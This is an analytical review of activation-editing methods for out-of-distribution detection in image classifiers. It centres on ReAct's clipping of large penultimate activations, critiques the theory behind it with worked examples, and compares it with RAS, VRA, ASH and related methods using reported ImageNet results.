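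*DAVIS* corrects the impression that OOD images activate the whole layer more strongly. It does not settle whether the spread across units is larger for OOD images, because counting the units with higher activations on each dataset gives neither the spread nor the skewness. *DAVIS* also compares spatial spread within each channel before pooling, and most channels again have higher values on ImageNet. On the same pair of datasets, then, variance across units is larger for the OOD images according to Sun and colleagues, while spatial variance is larger for the ID images in most channels.

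Guglielmo and Masana compared ranked activation profiles. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, the highest-ranked activations were stronger on all five of their OOD sets than on ImageNet, and the low-ranked ones were weaker. (With a CIFAR-10 network they found the reverse.)

This supports Sun and colleagues by showing that the typical OOD image itself has stronger top activations, which their plots leave open. Sorting discards the identity of the units, so a dataset full of foliage cannot produce a peak in the profile just by repeatedly activating the same few units. One of the five datasets, SSB-hard, draws on 980 categories and is about as varied as ImageNet, which makes narrow content an even less likely explanation for this result.

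However, the ranked profile cannot show whether the strong activations fall on the same units from one image to the next, which they must for the unit means to be uneven. Testing this would require computing the unit means on a broad OOD set such as SSB-hard and comparing their variance and skewness with those on ImageNet.

Plots of individual units cannot fill this gap. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* has histograms of pre-ReLU activations for four randomly chosen ResNet-50 channels on ImageNet and on OOD images. These show the spread within each channel, and four channels out of 2,048 are unlikely to include one of the few with an extreme average. If 1% of the channels had extreme averages, a random choice of four would miss all of them 96% of the time.

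## The argument from skewed activations to inflated confidence

Sun and colleagues attribute overconfidence on OOD images to a few hidden units that respond very strongly. The final layer multiplies these high activations by its weights and may produce some very high logits, which raise the softmax probability and the energy score. Sun and colleagues infer that clipping the high activations should lower the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images. Their mathematics covers only the clipping, but a small example shows how uneven activations can raise confidence.

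### One large activation

In this invented example, a network has four hidden units and four classes. Each unit has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and the constants b are zero, so the logits equal the activations.

| Activations | Highest softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 2.39 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.4 | 0.89 | 3.52 |
| the same, clipped at 1: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 0.43 | 1.85 |

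Both images have an average activation of 1. They differ only in single-input spread, which is 0 for the first image and 1.92 for the second. The second, uneven image gets a much higher probability and a higher energy score. Clipping activations at 1 doesn't change the even image, but it lowers the uneven image's energy score below the even image's.

The energy score behaves like this because log Σ exp(f_k) is a convex function of the logits, meaning that its value at the average of two sets of logits is never more than the average of its values at the two sets. For K classes with an average logit of m, the energy score is therefore at least m + log K, and it equals this minimum only when all the logits are equal. In the example, the minimum is 1 + log 4 = 2.39. When the logits are not too far apart, the score exceeds the minimum by about half their variance over classes. For the uneven image,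 this approximation gives 2.39 + 0.96 = 3.35, a little below the true 3.52.

Skewness has its own, smaller effect. The activations (⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 2) and (1⅓, 1⅓, 1⅓, 0) both have a mean of 1 and a variance of ⅓, but the first set is skewed to the right and the second to the left. Their energy scores are 2.58 and 2.52, so most of the increase over 2.39 comes from the spread. The direction of the skew has a much larger effect on the highest softmax probability, which is 0.56 for the first set and 0.31 for the second.

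This argument depends on the weights. If the fourth unit has a weight of −1 for its class instead of 1, the even image has an energy score of 2.14 and the uneven one 1.31, and clipping raises the uneven image's score to 1.39. The energy score is convex in the logits, but whether uneven activations produce uneven logits with a few high values depends on which weights multiply the large activations.

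The example also concerns the spread of activations within a single input. Sun and colleagues observed a larger spread across units, which does not imply a larger spread within a single input. But for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ranked profiles that Guglielmo and Masana measured suggest that typical OOD images do have the stronger peaks.

### The model of ID and OOD activations

Sun and colleagues model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian. For each unit, they draw a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_in, and replace it with zero if it is negative. All units share μ and σ_in, which corresponds to the flat line in their ImageNet plot.

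On OOD inputs, each unit's activation varies around its own centre, and Sun and colleagues assume that the centres have a positively skewed distribution. They average over the centres and model the pre-ReLU activations as an epsilon-skew-normal distribution with mode μ, scale σ_out and skewness parameter ε, which is negative for positive skew. After ReLU, this becomes a rectified epsilon-skew-normal distribution.

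The ID model is the special case with ε = 0 and σ_out = σ_in. The mode μ is the same for ID and OOD images. "Variance" here means the variance of all of a dataset's activations pooled together.

### How much clipping removes

Clipping at c reduces an activation z by z − c if z is above c and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The expected reduction is therefore the mean of max(z − c, 0). If c is positive and at least as large as μ, the part of the distribution above c lies entirely to the right of the mode, so neither ReLU nor the left half of the curve affects it.

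Let a = c − μ be the distance from the mode to the threshold, and let s = (1 − ε)σ be the width of the right half. At a distance t to the right of the mode the density is φ(t/s)/σ, so the expected loss is the integral of (t − a)φ(t/s)/σ from a to infinity. It splits into two standard integrals:

- ∫ t φ(t/s) dt = s²φ(a/s)
- ∫ φ(t/s) dt = s[1 − Φ(a/s)], where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u

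Multiplying the second by a, subtracting it from the first and dividing by σ gives the formula that Sun and colleagues derive:

Expected loss = (1 − ε)²σφ(a/((1 − ε)σ)) − (1 − ε)a[1 − Φ(a/((1 − ε)σ))]

They plot it for μ = 0.5 and c = 1, so that a = 0.5. With σ = 0.5 and no skew, a/s is 1, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.042. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| | ε = 0 | ε = −0.4 |
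|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.137 |
| σ = 1 | 0.198 | 0.481 |

If ID activations are like the top left cell and OOD activations are like the bottom right, clipping removes more than eleven times as much from an average OOD activation as from an average ID one. Sun and colleagues state in Remark 1 that a larger spread or a stronger positive skew increases the amount that clipping removes.

They infer Remark 1 from the plot, but it holds for any threshold above the mode. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ is φ(a/σ), which is always positive. The loss for a skewed distribution equals (1 − ε) times the loss for a normal distribution of width (1 − ε)σ, so making ε more negative increases both factors.

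The values in the table only illustrate the formula. Sun and colleagues did not fit σ or ε to the activations of any dataset, so the factor of eleven is not a prediction about a real network.

### Skewness or a higher mean

In the table, going from ε = 0 to ε = −0.4 more than triples the loss when σ is 0.5. This increase may not be due to skewness alone, because the comparison holds the mode fixed, and stretching the right side of a distribution around a fixed mode also raises its mean. According to the moment formula in *On the Robustness and Asymptotic Properties for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Parameters*, the mean before ReLU rises from 0.50 to 0.82 in this case.

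Comparing a skewed distribution with a normal one of the same mean and standard deviation separates the effect of skewness from that of the mean. Sun and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it can be made with their formula. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 0.042 for the normal distribution and 0.054 for the one with ε = −0.4. With a standard deviation of 1, the losses are 0.198 and 0.217. Skewness still increases the loss, but only by about 10% to 30%. Most of the apparent effect of skewness in the plot comes from the higher mean.

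That higher mean is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Guan and colleagues and in *DAVIS*, which mostly show stronger activations on ID images. If OOD activations are not larger on average, the model's argument for clipping depends almost entirely on their larger spread. Remark 1 would still hold in that case, even with no skewness, because doubling the standard deviation alone multiplies the loss by almost five.

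### Positive skew as a premise

Sun and colleagues call the skew of OOD activations an "empirically verifiable assumption". They base it on their histograms of unit means and leave its cause for later research. The model therefore cannot explain why the activations are skewed.

The histograms do not quite support the model's premise, which is that the centres of the units' activations are skewed before ReLU. They show each unit's average activation after ReLU, and ReLU can produce skewed averages from symmetric centres. For example, if three units have centres of −1, 0 and 1, and each varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, their averages after ReLU are about 0.00, 0.20 and 1.00, which are skewed to the right.

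The model also gives ID activations no skew except what ReLU adds, but the clipping thresholds that Sun and colleagues report contradict this. A rectified Gaussian with μ = 0.285 and σ = 0.558 matches the 65th and 90th percentiles of their ImageNet activations, but its 99th percentile is 1.58, while the measured one is 2.25. Real ID activations therefore have a longer right tail than the model allows, and clipping removes more from them than the model predicts. The rectified Gaussian would also make 30% of activations exactly zero, although the measured tenth percentile is 0.06. The network averages 49 rectified positions per channel, which should make exact zeros rarer than in the model.

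### From activations to logits

A detector works with scores computed from logits, so lower activations matter only if they lower the logits. Sun and colleagues make this step in their Remark 2. In their model, clipping lowers the expected activation of every unit by the same amount δ more on OOD images than on ID images. The expected drop in the logit of class k is then larger for OOD images by δ times the sum of that class's weights. If this sum is positive for every class, clipping lowers every expected logit more on OOD images than on ID images.

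Suppose the weights for one class sum to 10, again an invented number. Given the losses in opposite corners of the table, clipping lowers that class's expected logit by 0.42 on ID images and by 4.81 on OOD images. Sun and colleagues conclude that clipping widens the gap between ID and OOD energy scores.

If every unit has the same expected activation and every class has a positive weight sum, as the argument assumes, then the dataset with the higher average activation also has the higher expected logit for every class. The paper does not discuss this implication. In the model, the OOD data has the higher average activation after ReLU, 1.18 for the OOD corner of the table compared with 0.54 for the ID corner. Clipping lowers these averages to 0.70 and 0.50, so OOD images still have the higher expected logits.

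A detector that accepts high scores would then tend to accept OOD images more often than ID images, with or without clipping. But real energy scores tend to be higher for ID images, even without clipping. Something that the model leaves out must raise the scores of ID images. The obvious candidate is that training aligns the activations of a familiar image with the weights of its class, which a model cannot represent if all its units behave alike.

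### Units that do not behave alike

Remark 2 holds only if δ is equal across units. But the research began with the observation that some units have much higher average activations than others on OOD data. Clipping reduces those units' activations the most, so the extra reduction is uneven, and its effect on a logit depends on the weights of those few units.

A class with weights 1, 1 and −1 has a positive weight sum. If clipping removes an extra 0.3 from each OOD activation, the logit of that class drops by an extra 0.3, consistent with Remark 2. If clipping instead removes an extra 0.9 from the third activation and nothing from the others, the average loss is the same but the logit rises by 0.9. So a positive weight sum does not guarantee that the logit drops when the losses are uneven.

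Sun and colleagues justify treating the units alike by describing the average over centres as an average over various OOD distributions, each of which gives the units different centres. If every unit were equally likely to have a high centre on the next OOD dataset, the expected loss would be equal across units. The result would then hold on average over many OOD datasets but could fail on any one of them, including iNaturalist. This assumption can't be tested with the histograms, because each shows many units on one dataset rather than one unit on many datasets.

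Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) start from the opposite premise, that "different features have distinct distributions". Their method, VRA, also edits activations, but it computes separate thresholds for each unit from that unit's ID activations. On CIFAR-100, this gave an FPR95 of 47.12%, compared with 56.35% when all units shared the same thresholds. This is evidence that units differ on ID data too, at least in the DenseNet they used for the comparison.

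### Weights that sum to a positive number

Sun and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that the weights of every class have a positive sum, because adding a positive constant to all the weights does not change the output probabilities or the predicted class. However, it does change the energy score. The following derivation is not in their paper.

Add a constant κ to every weight in the final layer. The logit of each class k becomes f_k + κΣ_i h_i(x), where the sum runs over all hidden units. Every logit of an image shifts by the same amount, so softmax probabilities stay as they were. The energy score shifts by that amount as well:

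log Σ_k exp(f_k + κΣ_i h_i(x)) = log Σ_k exp(f_k) + κΣ_i h_i(x)

The shift is proportional to the image's total activation, so it differs between images and can change how they rank. The modified network classifies images as before but scores them differently for detection. Xu and colleagues later proposed a score of this form deliberately, adding a multiple of the sum of the edited activations to the energy score.

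In the four-unit example, subtracting 1 from every weight leaves all the probabilities in the table unchanged, so clipping still lowers the highest probability of the uneven image from 0.89 to 0.43. But clipping now raises the image's energy score from −0.48 to 0.25, whereas it lowered the score with the original weights.

Assuming positive weight sums loses no generality for softmax confidence, but for the same reason Remark 2 is uninformative about that confidence. Subtracting a large enough constant from the weights makes every weight sum negative without changing the softmax probabilities, and the same algebra then shows that clipping lowers OOD logits less than ID logits. Remark 2 is informative for the energy score, but there the positive sums are a substantive assumption about the trained weights.

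Trained networks probably do not satisfy it. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the training gradient never changes the sum of one hidden unit's weights over all classes, because softmax ignores a shift common to all logits. Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, affects that sum, and it makes the sum decay exponentially towards zero. The paper confirmed this in a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet.

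If each unit's weights sum to zero over the classes, then all the weights in the final layer sum to zero, so the weight sums of the individual classes cannot all be positive. This is an inference from Kunin and colleagues' result, and Sun and colleagues do not report the sums for their ResNet-50. They say that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and that their experiments did not impose them.

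They also report that adding a positive constant to the weights and then clipping improves OOD detection, which they count as support for the theory, but they give no figures. The derivation above suggests another explanation. The constant adds a multiple of the total clipped activation to the energy score, and Guan and colleagues found that average activation alone separates ID from OOD images quite well.

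### Clipping without positive sums

If each unit's weights sum to zero over the classes, the average of an image's logits depends only on the constants b, so it is the same for every image. If clipping lowers some of an image's logits, it must therefore raise others. Clipping can still lower the energy score, which, when the average logit is fixed, depends only on the differences between the logits.

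In the four-unit network, subtracting 0.25 from every weight makes the weights of each unit and each class sum to zero. The uneven image then has logits of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 2.4. Clipping its activations at 1 changes the logits to −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.6. Their average stays at zero, but the energy score drops from 2.52 to 1.45. Under Remark 2, ID and OOD logits would not differ here, because δ is multiplied by a weight sum of zero.

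Convexity therefore seems a better basis for the argument than Remark 2. High activations would then inflate the score by pushing a few logits far above the rest, and clipping would reduce that difference. But this requires the units with the largest activations on OOD images to have large positive weights for the same classes, which neither the skewness nor the spread of the activations guarantees.

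### Average scores and overlapping scores

Remark 2 compares averages, but a detector has to separate individual images. Suppose ID scores average 10 and OOD scores average 8, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 92%. If a change to the activations widens the gap between the averages to 3 but raises both standard deviations to 3, the AUROC falls to 76%.

*DICE* (2021), a follow-up by Sun and Li, keeps only the weights that contribute most to each class. Its analysis attributes the improvement in detection to the combination of a larger difference between the average ID and OOD outputs and a smaller variance of the outputs. The theory for clipping covers only the difference in averages. It could probably be extended to variance, because clipping never increases the variance of a single activation. If the units were independent, clipping would never increase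 the variance of a logit either. But real units are correlated and the weights have both signs, so clipping could raise or lower a logit's variance.

Another problem is that Remark 2 takes the logit of a fixed class, such as "truck", and averages its drop over all images, most of which have nothing to do with trucks. For a small change in the logits, the energy score of an image falls by the average drop across classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities, so the most probable classes for that image matter most. The expected drop for "truck" over a whole dataset gives little information about the drops for those classes.

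Even as a claim about averages, the argument does not favor clipping over other edits. Xu and colleagues express ReAct's aim as an inequality, in which the edit should increase the gap between the average ID activation and the average OOD activation. They then maximize this gap over functions of a single activation z, with a penalty for changing ID activations. The solution is z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z)), where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD activations and λ sets the strength of the edit. This function lowers values that are more common on OOD images and raises those more common on ID images.

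When Xu and colleagues estimated the densities from histograms, with ImageNet as the ID data, the best function lowered very high activations, as clipping does. It also lowered very low ones and raised those in between. This is consistent with OOD activations being more spread out, with more values at both ends. A long right tail alone would not explain why the function also lowers very low activations.

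### What the theory proves

Sun and colleagues prove that, under the model and with positive weight sums, clipping lowers the logits of OOD images more than those of ID images on average. The first half of the result, that OOD images lose more activation, requires only that their activations have a larger spread, and it still holds if those activations are somewhat smaller on average.

They do not prove that skewness causes overconfidence. They assume that activations are skewed and derive a result about clipping, but they do not derive the confidence a network would assign to skewed activations and compare it with the confidence for symmetric ones. Better detection after clipping can show that high activations harm detection, but it cannot show that their skewness is the cause, because clipping also reduces the mean and spread of the activations.

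### A confidently recognised image

The image in the four-unit example with activations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 could also be an ID image. A network that has learned to recognise trucks should respond to a clear photograph of a truck with high activations in the units that detect wheels and cabs and lower ones elsewhere, and its high confidence would be correct. Clipping would still lower that confidence from 0.89 to 0.43, because it depends only on the activation values.

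Sun's thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, plots each unit's contribution to the output (its activation times its weight) for a network trained on CIFAR-10. For ID images and the class "airplane", only a subset of the units contributes. OOD images trigger a considerable share of the units, and the contributions vary a lot from image to image. Here the ID data have the concentrated pattern, and the larger spread on OOD data is within-unit spread, measured on contributions instead of activations.

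The flat line for ImageNet is an average over many photographs, so it doesn't show such peaks, but clipping is applied to each photograph separately. At the threshold of 1.00 that Sun and colleagues chose, clipping lowers the activations of about 200 units in an average ID photograph.

ID images might still fare better than OOD images under clipping for two reasons. One is that many moderate activations may support the correct class, rather than one or two extreme ones. Clipping at 1 leaves a logit of 3.4 unchanged if it comes from four units with activations of 0.85 and weights of 1, but lowers it to 1 if it comes from a single unit with an activation of 3.4 and the same weight. Clipping at 1.00 reduces the classifier's accuracy only from 75.08% to 73.75%, which is some evidence for broad support. But an image can keep its predicted class while its energy score drops considerably.

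The other possibility is that confident ID images score so far above the FPR95 threshold that clipping can lower their scores considerably without pushing them below it. The weakly recognised ID images determine that threshold. If they have few very high activations, clipping lowers the threshold only slightly, while OOD images with extreme activations drop below it. The model cannot represent this because it gives confident and weakly recognised ID images the same distribution of activations.

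## Clipping large activations as a test of the argument

If a few very large activations make a network overconfident on OOD images, then limiting those activations should make OOD images easier to detect. Sun and colleagues tested this with ReAct, which clips large activations in a trained network without changing its weights, and detection improved a great deal. But later methods that raise activations, or delete small ones and keep the large ones, also improve detection, so the success of clipping is hard to interpret.

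### The procedure

ReAct works as follows:

1. Pass ID images through the network, collect the penultimate activations of all units, and take their 90th percentile as the threshold c. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, c is 1.00.
2. For a new image, replace every activation above c by c. With c = 1, the activations 0.4, 0, 3.1 and 0.9 become 0.4, 0, 1 and 0.9.
3. Compute the logits from the clipped activations with the original weights, and the energy score from those logits.

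All units share the same threshold. A user who has accepted an image as ID can still classify it with the unclipped activations, so clipping need not reduce accuracy.

Sun and colleagues tested seven percentiles on images of Gaussian noise and chose the 90th, which had the best FPR95. It was also the best on the four real OOD sets, so they did not need those sets to find a good threshold.

### Results on ImageNet

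| OOD set | FPR95 without clipping | FPR95 with clipping | AUROC without clipping | AUROC with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 89.95% | 96.22% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 85.89% | 94.20% |
| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 82.86% | 91.58% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 85.99% | 89.80% |
| **Average** | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |

Clipping lowers FPR95 by more than 30 points on three of the sets but by only 6 on Textures, which had the lowest rate before clipping and has the highest after it. The three sets with large gains all show plants and landscapes, so the average is weaker evidence about other kinds of image than it seems. Hidden ImageNet objects probably do not explain the weak result on Textures, because Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found more of them in Places.

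How much clipping helps on Textures depends on the network. In the ImageNet network with weight normalisation, clipping cut FPR95 on Textures from 61.65% to 13.74%, the largest gain of the four sets. In the network with group normalisation, FPR95 on Textures fell from 69.17% to 62.50%, but AUROC also fell, from 83.22% to 81.76%. The ResNet-50 histograms show a heavy right tail for all four datasets, so they do not explain why clipping helps so much less on Textures in that network.

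Clipping also helped MobileNet-v2, where average FPR95 fell from 62.39% to 45.02% and AUROC rose from 84.91% to 89.47%.

The argument is about overconfidence, so the effect of clipping on softmax confidence matters too. With ResNet-50, clipping lowered the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 66.95% to 58.28% and raised its AUROC from 81.99% to 87.06%, which makes confidence a better guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution. The gain in AUROC is not much smaller than for the energy score, but the gain in FPR95 is only a third as large.

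### Raising and lowering the threshold

Sun and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with different thresholds:

| Percentile of ID activations | Threshold c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
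| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

The row for the 99th percentile is probably the best evidence for the argument, because it suggests that a few extreme activations cause much of the harm to out-of-distribution detection. At that threshold, clipping changes only about 20 of the 2,048 activations in an average ImageNet photograph and leaves accuracy unchanged. It still achieves about half of the full improvement in FPR95 and nearly two-thirds of the improvement in AUROC.

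Clipping at the 65th percentile, or 0.50, lowers AUROC to 74.14%, from 86.17% without clipping, though the network still classifies 67.14% of ID images correctly. This clipping makes all activations above 0.50 equal, so the differences among them must help to separate ID from OOD images. Many of these activations lie between 0.50 and 1.00, a range that clipping at the 90th percentile does not change.

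The theory does not predict this collapse. With the illustrative values from the previous section, the clipping-loss formula gives an average loss that is 0.44 larger for OOD activations than for ID activations at c = 1, and 0.58 larger at c = 0.5. By the reasoning of Remark 2, the lower threshold should therefore separate the two groups even better. The formula measures the average reduction in activation but does not account for the evidence for the correct class that clipping also removes.

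### Clipping earlier layers

In Sun and colleagues' tests, clipping earlier layers did harm, but less at greater depth. Clipping after the first of ResNet-50's four groups of convolutional layers raised FPR95 to 84.83%, after the second to 76.25% and after the third to 63.87%.

The result for the third group is slightly different by AUROC, which is 86.46% with clipping and 86.17% without, so clipping there has roughly no effect. The trend is only weak evidence that the distinctive activations appear late, because an early edit also disturbs every later computation.

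### What the improvement leaves open

Clipping changes the mean and spread of the activations as well as their skewness, so better detection could come from any of these changes. A useful control would remove the same total activation from each image, but evenly from all active units. If detection improved as much, the improvement would depend on how much activation was removed, not on whether it came from the peaks. Sun and colleagues did not run such a control.

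With skewness coefficients for the four datasets, one could also check whether clipping helps most where the unit means are most skewed.

Clipping also changes the scores of ID images, so the detector's threshold has to change too. Detection may improve because OOD scores fall further than ID scores, as the theory predicts, or because the scores within each group become less scattered. Either could explain the improvement in FPR95 and AUROC.

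Clipping also fails on some networks. Xu and colleagues tried it on ten ImageNet classifiers. It clearly helped seven and made almost no difference to MobileNetV3, but FPR95 rose from 54.33% to 67.81% on VGG-16 and from 50.49% to 59.02% on a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Either OOD images do not produce harmful peaks in those two networks, or the peaks on ID images are too useful to lose. Telling which would require measuring the activations.

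### Moving activations towards a reference profile

Guglielmo and Masana tested directly whether the direction of the edit matters. Their method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), starts from the ranked activation profile of the ID data. For each new image, it replaces the largest activation with the first value in that profile, the second-largest with the second value, and so on.

For example, in the invented table with four hidden units, the ID profile is 6, 2, 0, 0, and the second OOD image has the activations 5, 1, 2, 0. RAS changes these activations to 6, 0, 2, 0, which raises the first from 5 to 6 and lowers the second from 1 to 0.

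Guglielmo and Masana then applied each part alone. The downward version lowers only activations above the reference value for their rank, and the upward version raises only those below it. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, they report the energy scores as a mean and standard deviation over images, with the OOD figures averaged over SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O:

| Edit | ID scores | OOD scores | Gap between means | Change in AUROC |
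|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.16 ± 4.38 | 12.31 ± 2.48 | 4.85 | |
| Downward only | 16.16 ± 3.29 | 11.85 ± 1.96 | 4.31 | +2.01 points |
| Upward only | 17.94 ± 4.03 | 13.00 ± 2.20 | 4.94 | +2.17 points |
| Both (RAS) | 16.94 ± 3.12 | 12.55 ± 1.87 | 4.39 | +2.86 points |

Raising activations helps about as much as lowering them. That is awkward for an account in which detection fails because activations are too high.

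The downward version is even more surprising because it raises AUROC by 2.01 points although it brings the mean scores for ID and OOD images closer together. It lowers the mean by 0.99 for ID images and by only 0.47 for OOD images, whereas Remark 2 describes a larger drop for OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the gain in AUROC mainly to the smaller variance of the scores.

Clipping shrinks the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores by 11%, but it shrinks the standard deviation by 25% for ID scores and 21% for OOD scores, so the two groups overlap less. The standard deviations have to shrink proportionally more than the gap for this to happen. Halving every score, for example, would halve both and leave AUROC unchanged.

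These numbers do not show that ReAct works the same way, because the downward version of RAS is a different operation from clipping. In the example above, it leaves the peak of 5 unchanged, since the reference value for the top rank is 6, and removes the activation of 1. Clipping at 1.5 would reduce the 5 and the 2 to 1.5 and keep the 1. ReAct would also flatten the peaks of an image that matched the ID profile exactly, which RAS would leave unchanged. Testing the variance explanation for ReAct would require the same table of means and standard deviations before and after clipping.

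Guglielmo and Masana report results for 22 pairings of an ID set with an OOD set, across four ID datasets. Lowering activations increased AUROC in all 22, though sometimes by a few hundredths of a point. Raising activations reduced AUROC in five, including SSB-hard with ImageNet (by 0.38 points) and SVHN with CIFAR-10 (by 1.52). Lowering activations is therefore the safer edit, which gives the original argument some support.

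The full method, RAS, allows a stronger inference because it gives every image exactly the same set of activation values, arranged over the units in a different order. All images therefore have the same average activation, single-input spread and skewness. The energy score can depend only on which units rank highest and how well they match the weights of some class. With that information alone, ResNet-50 classifies 76.04% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.17% before, and detects OOD inputs better than with its original activations on most OOD sets. SSB-hard is an exception, with a loss of 0.80 points. The useful signal can therefore survive when images don't differ in spread or skewness.

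### Suppressing both ends

Xu and colleagues derived an ideal function that lowers very high and very low activations and raises those in between. The function depends on the OOD density, which is unknown in practice, so their method, VRA, approximates it with a simple rule. VRA sets activations below a lower cutoff α to zero, replaces those above an upper cutoff β with β, and leaves the rest unchanged. When α = 0, this rule is the same as ReAct's clipping.

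The lower cutoff is not very low, although they call the values it suppresses "abnormally low". The smallest lower cutoff they tried was the median of the ID activations. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they chose the 60th percentile for the lower cutoff and the 95th for the upper one, so the rule deletes most activations of an ordinary ID image.

On the four ImageNet sets, VRA brings the average FPR95 down to 25.49%, from 31.43% with ReAct. The average hides a split:

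| OOD set | ReAct | VRA | VRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38% | 15.70% | 15.48% |
| SUN | 24.20% | 26.94% | 23.50% |
| Places | 33.85% | 37.85% | 34.62% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 21.47% | 19.66% |

VRA does worse than ReAct on both scene datasets and far better on Textures, where clipping had helped least. Low activations therefore seem to matter more than high ones for texture images. They also seem to matter in VGG-16, where clipping alone raised FPR95 and VRA reduced it to 32.99%. But the two methods choose their thresholds differently, so deleting low values may not explain the whole difference.

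The VRA+ variant adds a constant γ to activations between the cutoffs. With β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, an activation of 1.4 becomes 1.9, and an activation of 3 becomes 1.5. An extreme activation then counts for less than a moderately high one, which never happens under ReAct. VRA+ has an average FPR95 of 23.31%, so the middle range appears to contain evidence worth amplifying.

Xu and colleagues also estimated the ideal function from the OOD test data to see how far this approach could go. FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 3.50% when they used all the data and was 13.09% when they used a random 1% of the ID and OOD data. No real detector could do this, since it would need examples of the images it is supposed to detect. The 3.50% figure also comes from a function fitted to the same images that it scores. The experiment shows that the values of individual activations hold far more information about a known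 OOD dataset than ReAct uses, but not how much of that information carries over to an unknown dataset.

### Keeping only the largest activations

A method from 2022 does almost the reverse of clipping. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ASH, which deletes the smallest activations of each image and keeps the largest. The cutoff is a percentile of that image's own activations, so ASH needs no reference values from the training data. It comes in three versions:

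- ASH-P sets everything below the cutoff to zero and leaves the remaining activations as they are.
- ASH-B does the same but gives all remaining activations one common value, chosen so that the image's total activation stays the same.
- ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the image's total activation before deletion and s₂ the total after it.

On the four ImageNet sets with ResNet-50, the results were as follows:

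| Method | Share of activations deleted | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 0% | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ASH-P | 60% | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| ASH-B | 65% | 22.73% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S | 90% | 22.80% | 95.12% |

ASH-P removes small activations and leaves large ones unchanged, yet it still improves detection, so small activations must cause some of the detection errors. When Djurisic and colleagues deleted the smallest 90% of activations, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 74.98%. The evidence for the correct class must therefore be mostly in the largest 10%, the same part of the range that ReAct clips.

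This does not refute Sun and colleagues. The gain from ASH-P is much smaller than the gain from clipping, and ASH-B, which deletes a similar share of activations, has less than half the FPR95 of ASH-P. ASH-B makes the surviving activations equal, so, like clipping, it prevents any unit from standing out. Unlike RAS, it preserves the image's total activation, which Guan and colleagues found to be a useful signal. On the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet, ASH-B's AUROC is about two points higher than RAS's, though ASH-B had the advantage of a tuned cutoff.

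ASH-S multiplies the largest activations instead of limiting them, but this conflicts with the argument much less than it seems to, because the multiplier is smaller for images whose activation is concentrated in a few units. If the top tenth of activations holds half of an image's total, s₁/s₂ is 2 and the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.4. If the top tenth holds only 40%, the ratio is 2.5 and the multiplier is about 12.2. ASH-S therefore penalises strong peaks too, but it lowers the score of the whole image instead of cutting the peaks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ranked profiles suggest that the images with concentrated activation are more often OOD. SCALE, a later method, uses the same multiplier without deleting any activations.

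Under both ReAct and ASH-S, dominance by a few units is a warning sign in this network. ReAct implies that the excess above the threshold is mostly noise, whereas ASH-S implies that the same high activations carry the class evidence and that the small ones are useful mainly for measuring how concentrated the image's response is.

### Deriving the rule from assumed distributions

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to calculate the best edit from assumptions about how ID and OOD activations behave, instead of choosing a rule and testing it. The paper extends work that Mondal, Xie and colleagues first published in 2025.

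Let Z be an original activation, Z̃ the edited one, and Y a label that says whether the input is ID or OOD. Their objective rewards a large Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the edited activations on ID and on OOD inputs. Without a restriction, one could push the two distributions apart for ever, so they add a penalty:

α[I(Z; Z̃) − βI(Z̃; Y)]

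Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The penalty favours edits that discard most of the original activation but keep information about whether the input is OOD. A larger α makes the penalty stronger. Z̃ varies randomly around a mean that depends on Z, and that mean is compared with existing shaping rules.

One analysis models ID activations with a normal distribution and tries three distributions for OOD activations: a normal one, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and a variant of the inverse Gaussian that puts most of its probability far from the ID mean. With a strong penalty, the best edit to the activations becomes flat for large values in all three cases, much like clipping. With a weak penalty, it can map larger activations to lower values. In the Laplace and inverse Gaussian cases,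 it also sets small activations to zero, as VRA and ASH do.

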